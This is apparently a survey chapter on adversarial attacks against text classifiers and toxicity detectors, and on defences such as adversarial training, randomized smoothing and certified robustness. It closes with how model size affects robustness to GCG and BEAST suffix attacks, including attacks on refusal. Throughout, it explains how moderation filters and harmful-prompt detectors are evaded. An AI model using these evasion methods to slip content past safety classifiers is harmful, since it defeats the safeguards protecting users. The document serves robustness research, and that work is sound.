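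Some of ToxicTrap's successful attacks expose clear errors by the detector. When it replaced "idiot" in "The village idiot" with another insult, the toxicity score fell from 92.83% to 0.066%. Other successes are doubtful. After ToxicTrap changed "shitty arena tour" to "lousy arena tour" in a tweet, the detector labelled the tweet benign, as many people would. Bespalov and colleagues noticed that swaps suggested by a masked language model sometimes left no toxic phrase in the text. ToxicTrap's constraints on meaning are automatic, so the share of genuine evasions is probably lower than 98%, by an unknown amount.

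Adversarial training helped against this attack. After Bespalov and colleagues retrained the tweet detector on ToxicTrap's output, the attack's success rate fell from 72% to 11%. Training on the output of five other attacks reduced that rate to 6%, but the detector's F1 score on unaltered tweets fell from 0.73 to 0.69.

### When people disagree about the label

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) sorts tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. It separates the first two because people often use highly offensive words without expressing hatred. Many earlier studies ignored this distinction.

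Gröndahl and colleagues used these labels to test models that classified text only as "hateful" or "not hateful". Every model except the one with the small vocabulary labelled 60% to 77% of the merely offensive tweets as hateful. Whether these are errors depends on the definition of "hateful", which the models had learned from different data sets. One data set contained personal attacks on Wikipedia, another racist and sexist tweets, and a third hatred of refugees and Muslims.

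The models that Gröndahl and colleagues tested had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.86 when the test data came from the same source as the training data, and between 0.11 and 0.51 when it didn't. When retrained on each source, the models all did about as well as one another. A detector's training data therefore affects what it classifies as hate much more than its design does.

Disagreement among annotators is a particular problem for adversarial examples, because the correct label must stay the same after the alteration. Suppose three of five annotators call a comment toxic before an alteration and two do so afterwards. The majority label has changed, although opinion has hardly moved. Researchers could instead compare the share of annotators who call each version toxic. The Wikipedia data set already has labels from ten people for each original comment, but researchers would have to collect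 as many for each altered version.

### What HateCheck's tests separate

Researchers can also leave out disputed cases. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) did this to build a set of functional tests for hate-speech detectors. A functional test checks one ability with a group of short texts that share a correct label. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example that a detector should label "I hate women" as hateful and "I hate pizza" as non-hateful.

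HateCheck has 3,728 cases in 29 tests, of which 18 cover different ways of expressing hate and 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They excluded humour because there was no consensus on when a joke is hateful. Five annotators labelled every case, and the researchers dropped any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with all others from the same template.

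They tested two BERT models, Perspective, and SiftNinja, a commercial detector from the company Two Hat. These are the accuracies on some of the tests, where "[group]" stands for a group such as Muslims or disabled people:

| Example | Correct label | BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]" | hateful | 88.6%, 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| "[group] lives do not matter" | hateful | 85.0%, 60.7% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
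| "No [group] deserves to die" | not hateful | 12.8%, 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" | not hateful | 29.1%, 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |
| "I live with two [group]" | not hateful | 20.6%, 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |

SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate but missed 92% of the plainest expressions of hatred, so it was evidently labelling most texts as non-hateful. Perspective showed the opposite pattern. It caught nearly all hateful statements containing a negation but misclassified nearly all harmless statements containing one, which suggests that the negation made little difference to its answer. An overall accuracy figure would hide both problems.

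HateCheck tests how classifiers handle spelling separately from how they handle meaning. On its five tests of hateful text with altered spelling, Perspective's accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 88.7%, while the BERT models scored between 37.6% and 69.9%. These tests use a fixed list of alterations, so a real attacker could probably lower accuracy further.

The fourth row of the table is an example of counter-speech, which objects to hate by referring to it. Several interviewees had complained that moderation systems flag such replies. A detector with Perspective's accuracy on this test would flag most counter-speech along with the abuse itself.

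*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides similar tests in ten languages, with 36,582 cases. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves, because most of the other languages have no direct equivalent.

### Harmless text that scores as toxic

Hosseini and colleagues had already found the problem with negation in 2017. Adding "not" to their nine phrases lowered the toxicity scores by only 9 percentage points on average, compared with 72 points for the altered spellings. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%. Four of the nine negated phrases scored above 80%, the default threshold in the commenting system Talk, so Talk would have warned their writers.

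A follow-up, *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018), gives an example of a comment that scored 86% with a negated insult and 25% once the negated insult was removed. The detector was therefore responding to the insult and hardly at all to the "not" in front of it. Gröndahl and colleagues found a similar effect with swear words, raising Perspective's score for "You are great" from 0.03 to 0.82 by inserting one.

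Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, tried to correct this with rules wrapped around an existing detector. Their program uses a grammatical tagger to split a comment into parts that a negation affects and parts that it doesn't, and the detector scores each part. If a negated part scores above 0.5, the program replaces its score s with 1 − s. It then averages the scores, weighting each part by its number of words. For one of the phrases from 2017, the calculation looks like this:

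| Part of the comment | Words | Detector's score | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Climate change is happening and it is" | 7 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| "not changing" | 2 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| "in our favor. If you think differently you are" | 9 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| "not an idiot" | 3 | 0.932 | 0.068 |

The weighted average is

(7 × 0.068 + 2 × 0.034 + 9 × 0.120 + 3 × 0.068) / 21 ≈ 0.09.

Alexiou and Mertoguno report a slightly different value, 0.107. Perspective gives the whole comment 0.80.

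However, most of this drop comes from the averaging rather than from negation. Even if the last part kept its original score of 0.932, the average would be only about 0.21, because only three of the 21 words are insulting. The same averaging could hide a real insult in a long comment that contains a harmless "not".

In a larger test, Alexiou and Mertoguno inserted "not" before toxic words in comments from two Jigsaw test sets, producing 382 and 418 negated comments. Perspective alone labelled 0.3% of them as harmless. Adding the rules above raised this to 82% and 87%. A version that estimates the weights from extra queries to Perspective reached 84% and 86%. Replacing negated words with antonyms reached only 37% to 42%, partly because many swear words have no antonym.

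The test treats every negated comment as harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would score 100%. It therefore doesn't measure how much abuse the rules let through. Some of the labels are also doubtful, since in one comment that Alexiou and Mertoguno discuss, the procedure chose two toxic words to negate but left many other highly toxic ones. Perspective's failure on negation is well supported, because it also scored 3.8% on HateCheck's hand-written cases, but the evidence for the repair is weak. The measurements may also be several years older than the paper, which cites web pages last accessed in April 2022.

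### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, searched toxicity detectors for the parts that an attack exploits. Models such as BERT have layers, each with several attention heads, which let the representation of one word draw on other words. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero. They called a head crucial if accuracy on ordinary text then dropped sharply, and vulnerable if the loss on altered text fell.

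In one study, classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments and on ToxiGen, a collection of GPT-3-generated statements about 13 minority groups. A white-box attack that used the gradient to choose word replacements reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.85% to 78.55% on Jigsaw and from 84.5% to 2.8% on ToxiGen.

The paper exists in two versions with very different results. In the first, switching off head 2 in layer 0 or head 3 in layer 1 raised BERT's accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments by only 8% to 9%. The later version identifies other heads and reports much larger gains, including 70.4 percentage points for RoBERTa on Jigsaw. It also adds Llama Guard 2, a language model with 8 billion parameters that screens text for harmful content. These are the later version's results for the single most vulnerable head:

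| Classifier and data | Head switched off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | Layer 9, head 5 | about 0.1% | 50.9% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | Layer 6, head 1 | about 0.1% | 71.6% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | Layer 9, head 5 | about 0.1% | 23.1% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | Layer 6, head 1 | about 0.1% | 24.0% |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | Layer 1, head 29 | 3.3% | 40.6% |

Accuracy starts near zero because these tests include only altered texts that had already fooled the classifier. The gains are therefore the share of successful attacks that the change undid. For BERT and RoBERTa, Furniturewala and Zubiaga chose the heads on one half of the altered texts and tested them on the other. The 70.4-point gain comes from a separate measurement, which agrees well with the result on the second half. For Llama Guard 2, they measured the 37.3-point gain on the same texts they used to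 find the head.

The cost on unaltered text seems small at first. On Jigsaw's natural mix, in which 7.9% of comments are toxic, switching off the head lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. On a test set that was half toxic, it cost 5 to 12 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga explain this by suggesting that these heads almost exclusively support toxic predictions, so that without them the classifier labels more text as harmless. They tested the idea by varying the share of toxic texts. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, with two heads switched off, the changes in percentage points were:

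| Share of toxic texts | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy gained on altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 87.1 |
| 30% | 10.9 | 67.6 |
| 50% | 19.5 | 48.6 |
| 70% | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| 90% | 36.9 | 9.9 |

The gain falls in almost a straight line as the share of toxic comments rises, and extending the line to a set of only toxic comments gives a gain of about zero. Nearly all the texts that the change recovered must therefore have been harmless comments that the attack had turned into false alarms. The change would do almost nothing to stop someone trying to get abuse past the filter. It would also make unaltered abuse easier to post, since a similar extrapolation suggests that the classifier would miss about 40 more of every 100 unaltered toxic comments.

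The ToxiGen results are more encouraging. When 90% of the texts were toxic, switching off two heads still recovered 38.4 points for RoBERTa and 15.5 for BERT, and clean accuracy changed by less than two points. For Llama Guard 2, Furniturewala and Zubiaga don't report how switching off the vulnerable head affects clean performance, although that head isn't among the ten that mattered most on ordinary text. The model's size gave it little protection, since a direct white-box attack succeeded on 80.45% of 2,000 ToxiGen statements.

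All these tests used texts altered to fool the intact classifier. An attacker who knew about the missing heads could search again for texts that fool the modified classifier.

Vulnerability also differed between the groups mentioned in the texts. In the first version's ToxiGen results, switching off the most sensitive head for each group raised accuracy on altered texts by 51.35% for statements about women and 29.83% for statements about Muslims. Most heads in layer 9 were vulnerable only for statements about Asian and Mexican people. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that demographic bias is built into the model's structure.

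That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The first comparison measures how much one repair helps each group, not how often attacks succeed against that group, and some group samples in the later version contain fewer than 30 texts. HateCheck provides better evidence of unequal treatment because it uses the same number of cases for each group, though it does not include an adaptive attacker. In its tests, both BERT models misclassified more content directed at some groups, such as women, than at others.

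## Which defences work, and what can be guaranteed?

The most common defence is to train the classifier on altered texts. This worked well against ToxicTrap attacks, but other results are less consistent. A low attack success rate shows only that the classifier resisted the particular attack tested. A few methods prove that no change within a stated set can alter the label, but the proof's usefulness depends on which changes the set includes.

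### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in C(x) of L(F_θ(x′), y) ].

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum trains the model to resist it. For images, researchers can approximate the inner maximum by following the gradient, because slightly changed pixel values still form an image. For text, a step along the gradient usually ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any word. There are also too many combinations of real words to try them all. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) allowed each word at most eight substitutes, and the median IMDB review still had 10^31 possible versions.

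Researchers therefore use approximations. The simplest is to attack the training texts once, add the results to the training data and retrain. When Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler, BERT's accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. One likely reason is that the added texts exploit the old model's weaknesses, while the next attack searches for weaknesses in the retrained model.

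Hauser and colleagues compared this approach with two others. One generates new altered texts throughout training, which is closer to the formula. The other replaces important words with random neighbours from an embedding space, without the search.

| How BERT was trained | TextFooler's success, AG News | Training time | TextFooler's success, Yelp | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 85.0% | 0.3 hours | 90.5% | 0.5 hours |
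| With altered texts collected once | 56.2% | 45 hours | 95.1% | 57 hours |
| With altered texts generated during training | 34.5% | 160 hours | 59.5% | 108 hours |
| With random substitutions | 52.4% | 6 hours | 29.8% | 9 hours |

Collecting altered texts once didn't help on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the altered texts made weak training data because Yelp reviews are so easy to attack, since 26% of the altered texts differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. The random substitutions did surprisingly well, but they had the advantage of using the same word-similarity threshold as the attack. The researchers also stopped the 108-hour run on Yelp before training had converged. None of the three methods lowered clean accuracy by as much as two percentage points, and random substitutions raised it slightly on AG News.

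A faster approximation changes the embeddings directly, in the direction that raises the loss most, so the model trains on points that may not correspond to any text. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a version that only allows changes in directions that lead towards real words. According to *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023), the benefit of gradient-based adversarial training varies considerably.

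A third approach trains on mixtures of synonyms. A mixture is a weighted average of the synonyms' embeddings, such as 50% "moving", 30% "touching" and 20% "affecting". The weights can change continuously, so the gradient can guide the search for the worst mixture. Each real synonym is a mixture with a weight of 100% on one word, so a model that withstands every mixture also withstands every listed synonym. But the search may miss the worst mixture, so this training doesn't guarantee that the model withstands them all.

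In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) tested ASCC, a defence of this type, on a small convolutional network that classifies IMDB reviews. With ASCC, the network's accuracy under three attacks was between 74.0% and 75.5%, compared with 0.6% to 2.6% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89.7% to 84.8%.

### Cleaning or varying the input

Other defences change the text before it reaches the classifier. In 2019, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton proposed using a word-recognition model to correct adversarial misspellings. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, write that a spell checker can easily fix typos, while Bouri and colleagues say only that it sometimes can. Spelling correction does nothing against TextFooler, whose replacements are all correctly spelled.

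A classifier could counter synonym swaps by treating all synonyms as the same word, but a synonym of a word's synonym may not be a synonym of the word itself. When Jia and colleagues linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, then to its neighbours' neighbours, and so on, one group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A defence called SEM uses smaller clusters. In Bouri and colleagues' tests on IMDB, SEM lowered clean accuracy by only about two points, but its accuracy under attack was about 62%, well below that of ASCC.

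*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) proposes rewriting the text to remove the attacker's changes. A simpler defence is to substitute words at random. In the earlier toy example, TextFooler changed "a slow but moving film" to "a slow but affecting film", which the classifier scored 0.46 positive. Suppose the defence makes three copies and picks the adjective at random in each, giving "touching" (0.81), "stirring" (0.63) and "affecting" (0.46). The average is 0.63, so the label returns to positive. This works because the attack depended on one particular word, which random changes tend to remove.

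Hauser and colleagues made eight copies of each text, replaced 40% of the words in each (apart from stop words) and added up the classifier's raw scores. They combined this with training on random substitutions. On AG News, TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 3.93%, while clean accuracy went from 94.57% to 93.84%. Without the training, the copies reduced clean accuracy to 87.89%.

The 3.93% comes from an easy test, because TextFooler attacked the classifier without the random copies. Hauser and colleagues then checked how many of the successful attacks the copies reversed. They note that a real attacker would query the whole system, and leave that test to future work. They expect the system to remain hard to attack because its random answers make the important words hard to find. That is plausible, but an attacker could submit each candidate several times and average the scores.

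Similar defences appeared in 2022. *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (2022) reports restoring the original accuracy against six attacks. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, classify several random samples of a text and combine the predictions. They expect attackers to respond with larger changes that make most of the samples fail.

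### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a specific defence. Researchers need such attacks because a defence can stop a standard attack without making the classifier any more robust.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes a case of this in text classification. A classifier converts its raw scores into probabilities. For two labels with raw scores s₁ and s₂, the probability of the first is

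p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)/T)),

where T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose an extremely confident classifier gives a review the raw scores 40 and −40, and deleting an important word changes them to 38 and −38. Both probabilities are so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1. TextFooler would conclude that the word has no importance, and would reach the same conclusion about most other words. With nothing to guide its search, it often fails, and the classifier looks robust.

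An attacker who can see the raw scores can make the word's importance visible again just by raising the temperature. With T = 20, the probabilities are 0.982 before the deletion and 0.978 after it. The temperature never changes which label has the higher score, so the classifier's decisions stay the same. The paper shows that rescaling lets the attack find adversarial examples again, so the apparent gain in robustness was not real. This kind of overconfidence can arise by accident, so the researchers recommend rescaling the temperature in every robustness evaluation. They also found that scaling it during training can make a classifier genuinely more robust.

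Defensive distillation, a method from image recognition, trains a second network on the probabilities produced by the first. This hides the gradient from attacks that add it to the image, but Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence on images with a slightly modified attack. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that distillation didn't have the effect on two text data sets that it initially had on images. This is probably because the text attack used the gradient only to rank words, and even a badly distorted gradient can be good enough for that.

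A classifier trained to resist one attack can still fail against a stronger search. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a character-based classifier on the output of a fast version of their attack, but according to Jia and colleagues, a slower and more thorough search still fooled it. Defences tested only on texts made to fool the undefended model, such as switching off attention heads in toxicity detectors, may also fail against an attack aimed at the defended model.

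### Carrying intervals through the network

Certified robustness covers every text in the allowed set, including those that no attack has tried. Jia and colleagues achieve this with interval bounds. For each word position, they record the lowest and highest value in each embedding dimension across the original word and all its permitted replacements.

The embeddings from the earlier HotFlip example show how this works. They were (0.8, 0.2) for "moving", (0.7, 0.2) for "touching" and (0.5, 0.6) for "affecting". The first number therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and the second between 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose an invented classifier adds twice the first number to twice the second, subtracts 1, and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. The lowest possible result is

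2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.4.

This is above zero, so neither replacement can change the label.

If the classifier subtracts 1.5 instead of 1, the three words score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, so the label is still safe. But the lowest score the intervals allow is now −0.1, so the method can't certify the label. That score comes from the point (0.5, 0.2), which combines the lowest values from two different words and isn't a word itself. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that an attack exists.

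In a real network, the intervals at each layer determine those at the next, and the intervals at the last layer give the range of the final scores. One pass through the network covers all 10^31 versions of a review. Jia and colleagues needed five seconds to check 1,000 reviews, while a genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

The intervals are far too wide for a normally trained network, so Jia and colleagues trained the network to narrow them. They minimised

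(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst loss,

where κ sets the weight of the bound. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Training | Correct after the genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true accuracy under the worst permitted substitutions lies between the two columns. For the last network, the gap is less than one point. On SNLI, where only the hypothesis could change, the best result was 72.7% certified accuracy and 75.0% accuracy after the attack. Training on randomly altered text worked much better on SNLI than on IMDB, with 68.5% accuracy after the attack, probably because a short hypothesis has far fewer versions to cover.

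Training with interval bounds reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Interval bounds also work badly for deep networks, because each layer widens the intervals. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, couldn't get a usable result with them for BERT.

### Letting random copies vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this limit with randomised smoothing, which needs only the classifier's outputs. It replaces words in a text at random, classifies many such copies and returns the label with the most votes. Hauser and colleagues' defence also uses random copies, but Ye and colleagues prove a bound on how far an attacker can shift the vote.

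For each word, the proof uses a synonym set, which contains the replacements the attacker can choose, and a perturbation set, which contains the words the system may substitute at random. When the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the system draws from the synonym's perturbation set instead. If that set is nearly the same as the original word's, the copies are nearly the same too, and the vote can hardly change.

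For each word, let r be the share of its perturbation set that it has in common with the perturbation set of its worst-matching synonym. If the attacker may change every word, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

q = 1 − (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_L),

where L is the number of words. The label is safe if the gap between the top two shares is greater than 2q, because an attack could take q from the leader and give q to its rival.

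Take "a slow but moving film" again, and suppose that only "slow" and "moving" have synonyms. Each perturbation set has 100 words. The worst synonym of "slow" has 95 of them in common with "slow", and the worst synonym of "moving" has 90 in common with "moving". Then

q = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145.

If 88% of the copies are labelled positive and 12% negative, the gap is 0.76, well above 2q = 0.29. Even in the worst case, positive would still have 73.5% of the vote and negative 26.5%, so no combination of listed synonyms can change the label. If the vote were 60% to 40%, the gap of 0.20 would be too small for a certificate.

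Ye and colleagues make it possible to certify long texts this way by building the perturbation sets from chains of synonyms. If a chain contains no more than 100 words, every word in it has the same perturbation set, so the overlap is complete and the word adds nothing to q. Words with incomplete overlap raise q quickly. If a text has 14 words with an overlap of 95% each, q is 0.51, so 2q is above 1 and even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify the text.

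But long chains connect words with different meanings, as Jia and colleagues found. The size limit on the perturbation sets therefore has to balance two problems. Ye and colleagues varied it for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Maximum set size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

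Small sets overlap too little to produce many certificates, and very large ones destroy the meaning of the copies. With the best setting, BERT reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB, compared with 91% clean accuracy for ordinary BERT. The method does far worse on some data, such as Amazon reviews, where the convolutional network reached only 24.9%, still above the 14.0% from interval bounds. Zhao and colleagues also found a larger drop in clean accuracy, from 96% to 82%, when they tested SAFER.

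The certificate applies to the voting system, not to the original classifier. It holds only with high probability because the votes are a sample. Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each text to reach 99.9% confidence. Processing that many copies is practical for a benchmark of 500 texts but not for a busy comment section.

### Reordering, insertion and deletion

Zhang and colleagues extended smoothing to changes other than substitution. Their framework, Text-CRS, matches the random changes to the attack:

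| Attack | Random changes to each copy |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Replace words with synonyms, favouring close ones |
| Reordering | Shuffle words within groups |
| Insertion | Shuffle all the words and add random noise to their embeddings |
| Deletion | Shuffle all the words and blank out some at random |

Each certificate has a radius, which is the largest change it covers. For reordering, the radius is

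λ × (p_A − p_B),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels and λ is half the size of the groups. If the system shuffles a whole 200-word text, λ is 100. With a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 80, and the certificate covers any reordering in which the distances moved by all the words add up to less than 80. For example, moving one word 30 places forward also shifts 30 other words by one place each, for a total of 60.

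On IMDB with BERT, Zhang and colleagues' best certified accuracies were 89.6% for substitution, 92.4% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. These are close to ordinary BERT's clean accuracy of 91.5%, but they are given without a radius, so they appear to count every text for which the method could certify any change at all. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows and eventually reaches zero. Ye and colleagues' 87.35% is a stronger kind of result because it covers synonym swaps at every position at once.

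The insertion certificate also does not cover every insertion. It measures distance in the embedding space, and at a radius of 2, BERT could withstand only about 11% of random insertions drawn from the 50 closest words.

Zhang and colleagues also tested texts that five attacks had altered to fool an ordinary classifier. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%, a 64% improvement over earlier methods. Most of that improvement comes from scoring SAFER as zero on the four attacks that it can't certify. When they counted the texts that SAFER labelled correctly, the difference between the two methods was 5.5 points.

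### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for "a slow but moving film" covers only the listed synonyms of "slow" and "moving", so it doesn't cover a typo ("a slow but movng film"), a synonym missing from the list, or a paraphrase ("it drags, but I cried"). An attacker doesn't have to use the defender's list. Ye and colleagues require synonyms to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler, as published, requires only 0.7. Ye and colleagues argue that BERT's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least its certified 87.35%, but this follows only if TextFooler stays within their synonym table. They suggest adding an unknown-word marker to every synonym set as a simple way to cover unlisted words, but acknowledge that better solutions may exist.

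A narrow list of allowed word substitutions makes certification easier. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints, its success rate against undefended BERT on IMDB fell to 13.9%. A high certified accuracy may therefore partly reflect how little the attacker is allowed to change.

If the list of allowed substitutions is too wide and includes a word that changes the correct label, the certificate guarantees a mistake. Jia and colleagues started from substitutions that people in an earlier study had judged to preserve the label, and used a language model to exclude implausible ones. Deletion and reordering carry a greater risk. A classifier certified against the deletion of any one word must give "not worth seeing" and "worth seeing" the same label. On an entailment task, a classifier certified against reordering would have to treat "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor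 paid the doctor" alike. Zhang and colleagues tested only news topics and reviews, where word order matters less.

Researchers can measure certified accuracy only on texts whose correct label they already know. In actual use, a certificate shows that the classifier's label won't change, but that label may still be wrong.

### Certificates since 2025

Bouri and colleagues returned to small networks in 2026. Their method limits how steeply a network's output can change, using a bound M on its slope, and how sharply the slope itself can change, using a bound T on its curvature. If δ is the change to the input, the output can change by at most

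Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|,

with the sums running over the input's coordinates. However, M already limits the slope over the whole range of inputs, so the first sum is a valid bound without the second. The curvature term can only loosen the guarantee. Any benefit has to come from training the network to have low curvature.

The paper's main result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo questions. This is the share of 1,000 correctly labelled texts that kept their label under a particle-swarm attack, so it isn't a certificate. The network labelled only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack across all texts would be about 57%.

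Bouri and colleagues compare this with 67.3% for GBM, an earlier method that uses only the slope and has a clean accuracy of 72.8%. The new method is better if GBM's figure also covers only correctly labelled texts, which would make it about 49% of all texts, but GBM is better if the figure already covers all texts. It may do so, because the paper's IMDB figures for interval bounds (75.9% under attack, 81.7% clean) closely match those of Jia and colleagues, who counted all texts.

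Work on larger models mostly uses smoothing, because it doesn't depend on the network's structure. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models that classify sentiment, with 1,000 randomly altered copies of each text, so 2,000 texts require two million runs of the model. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses smoothing for the same reason. It describes an earlier way to certify a harmful-prompt detector by deleting parts of a prompt and checking what is left. If an attacker adds a misleading suffix, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the guarantee can cover very long suffixes. But it holds only if the detector classifies the original as harmful.

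## Are larger language models harder to fool as classifiers?

Larger language models are often somewhat harder to fool than smaller ones, but not reliably. Most of the attacks described so far targeted BERT or smaller networks. Researchers can turn a larger model into a classifier by fine-tuning or prompting it. To fine-tune it, they replace the layer that predicts the next word with a classification head, a small layer that scores each label, and then train the model on the task. To prompt a general model, they ask it in ordinary words whether a comment is toxic, for example, and read the label from its answer. Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test of size because every model can get the same training.

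### Fine-tuned models from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families of models. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments), so they differ in little except size. As classifiers, they have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models are newer, and those tested have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

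The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples per task. Two tasks were standard, detecting spam and classifying the sentiment of IMDB reviews. In two others, Helpful and Harmless, the model had to identify the more helpful or more harmless of two chatbot conversations. Two more were artificial. In PasswordMatch, the model had to determine whether two passwords were identical, and in WordLength, which of two words was longer. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5's chat versions refused harmful requests, which required another model to judge the responses.

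All three attacks append tokens to the text. RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until the label flips or the budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also appends ten tokens, but it uses the gradient to find promising swaps, as HotFlip does, and keeps the best one at each step. BEAST uses beam search to build a 25-token ending and needs no gradient.

In one example, GCG added "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" and more such words to an email about a failed download. The added words look strange but don't change whether the email is spam, so validity is less of a problem here than with synonym swaps. Howe and colleagues also checked a random sample by hand for the tasks where the correct label could change. Some cases are still debatable, such as a BEAST example from the Harmless task that ends with "They say you're too moronic", which might affect how a reader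 judges the conversation above it.

On IMDB, ten steps of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On Spam, however, attacks succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam. Results for Helpful and Harmless are harder to interpret because no model reached 75% accuracy on the original texts.

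Robustness improved steadily with size only on the refusal task. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' earlier safety training, since larger models learn more from each example of an attack.

The 20% on IMDB is also not a ceiling. The researchers chose attack strengths that would keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, and more computing raised success smoothly at every size. They describe the trend with a straight line,

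log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b,

where p is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's computing, and a and b depend on the model and task. Suppose a is 1 and an attack succeeds 2% of the time. With ten times the computing, the odds p/(1 − p) rise tenfold, from 0.0204 to 0.204, and the success rate becomes 17%. Another factor of ten takes it to 67%.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

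Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked texts. In each round, they attacked 200 more texts using the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary texts. The attack grew from 8 to 64 GCG steps during training. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

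Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked texts, to reach a given level of robustness. But they used more computing overall, because each round requires more of it. A larger model would help a moderation team that has few attacked texts, but a team with limited computing might prefer a smaller one.

Training against GCG also protected models from some new attacks. Models of every size resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted when the tokens came at the beginning, so an attacker who knows that a classifier has trained only on altered endings can put similar tokens there instead.

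*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) interprets these results similarly, describing the effect of model size as weak and the gains from adversarial training as largely specific to the attack used.

### Comparing the costs of attack and defence

If both sides can buy more computing, the important question is how quickly each has to increase its spending. For each model, Howe and colleagues plotted the computing spent on adversarial training, D, against the computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, A. Both axes are logarithmic. A straight line with slope s on such a plot means

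A = k × Dˢ,

where k is a constant, so doubling D multiplies A by 2ˢ.

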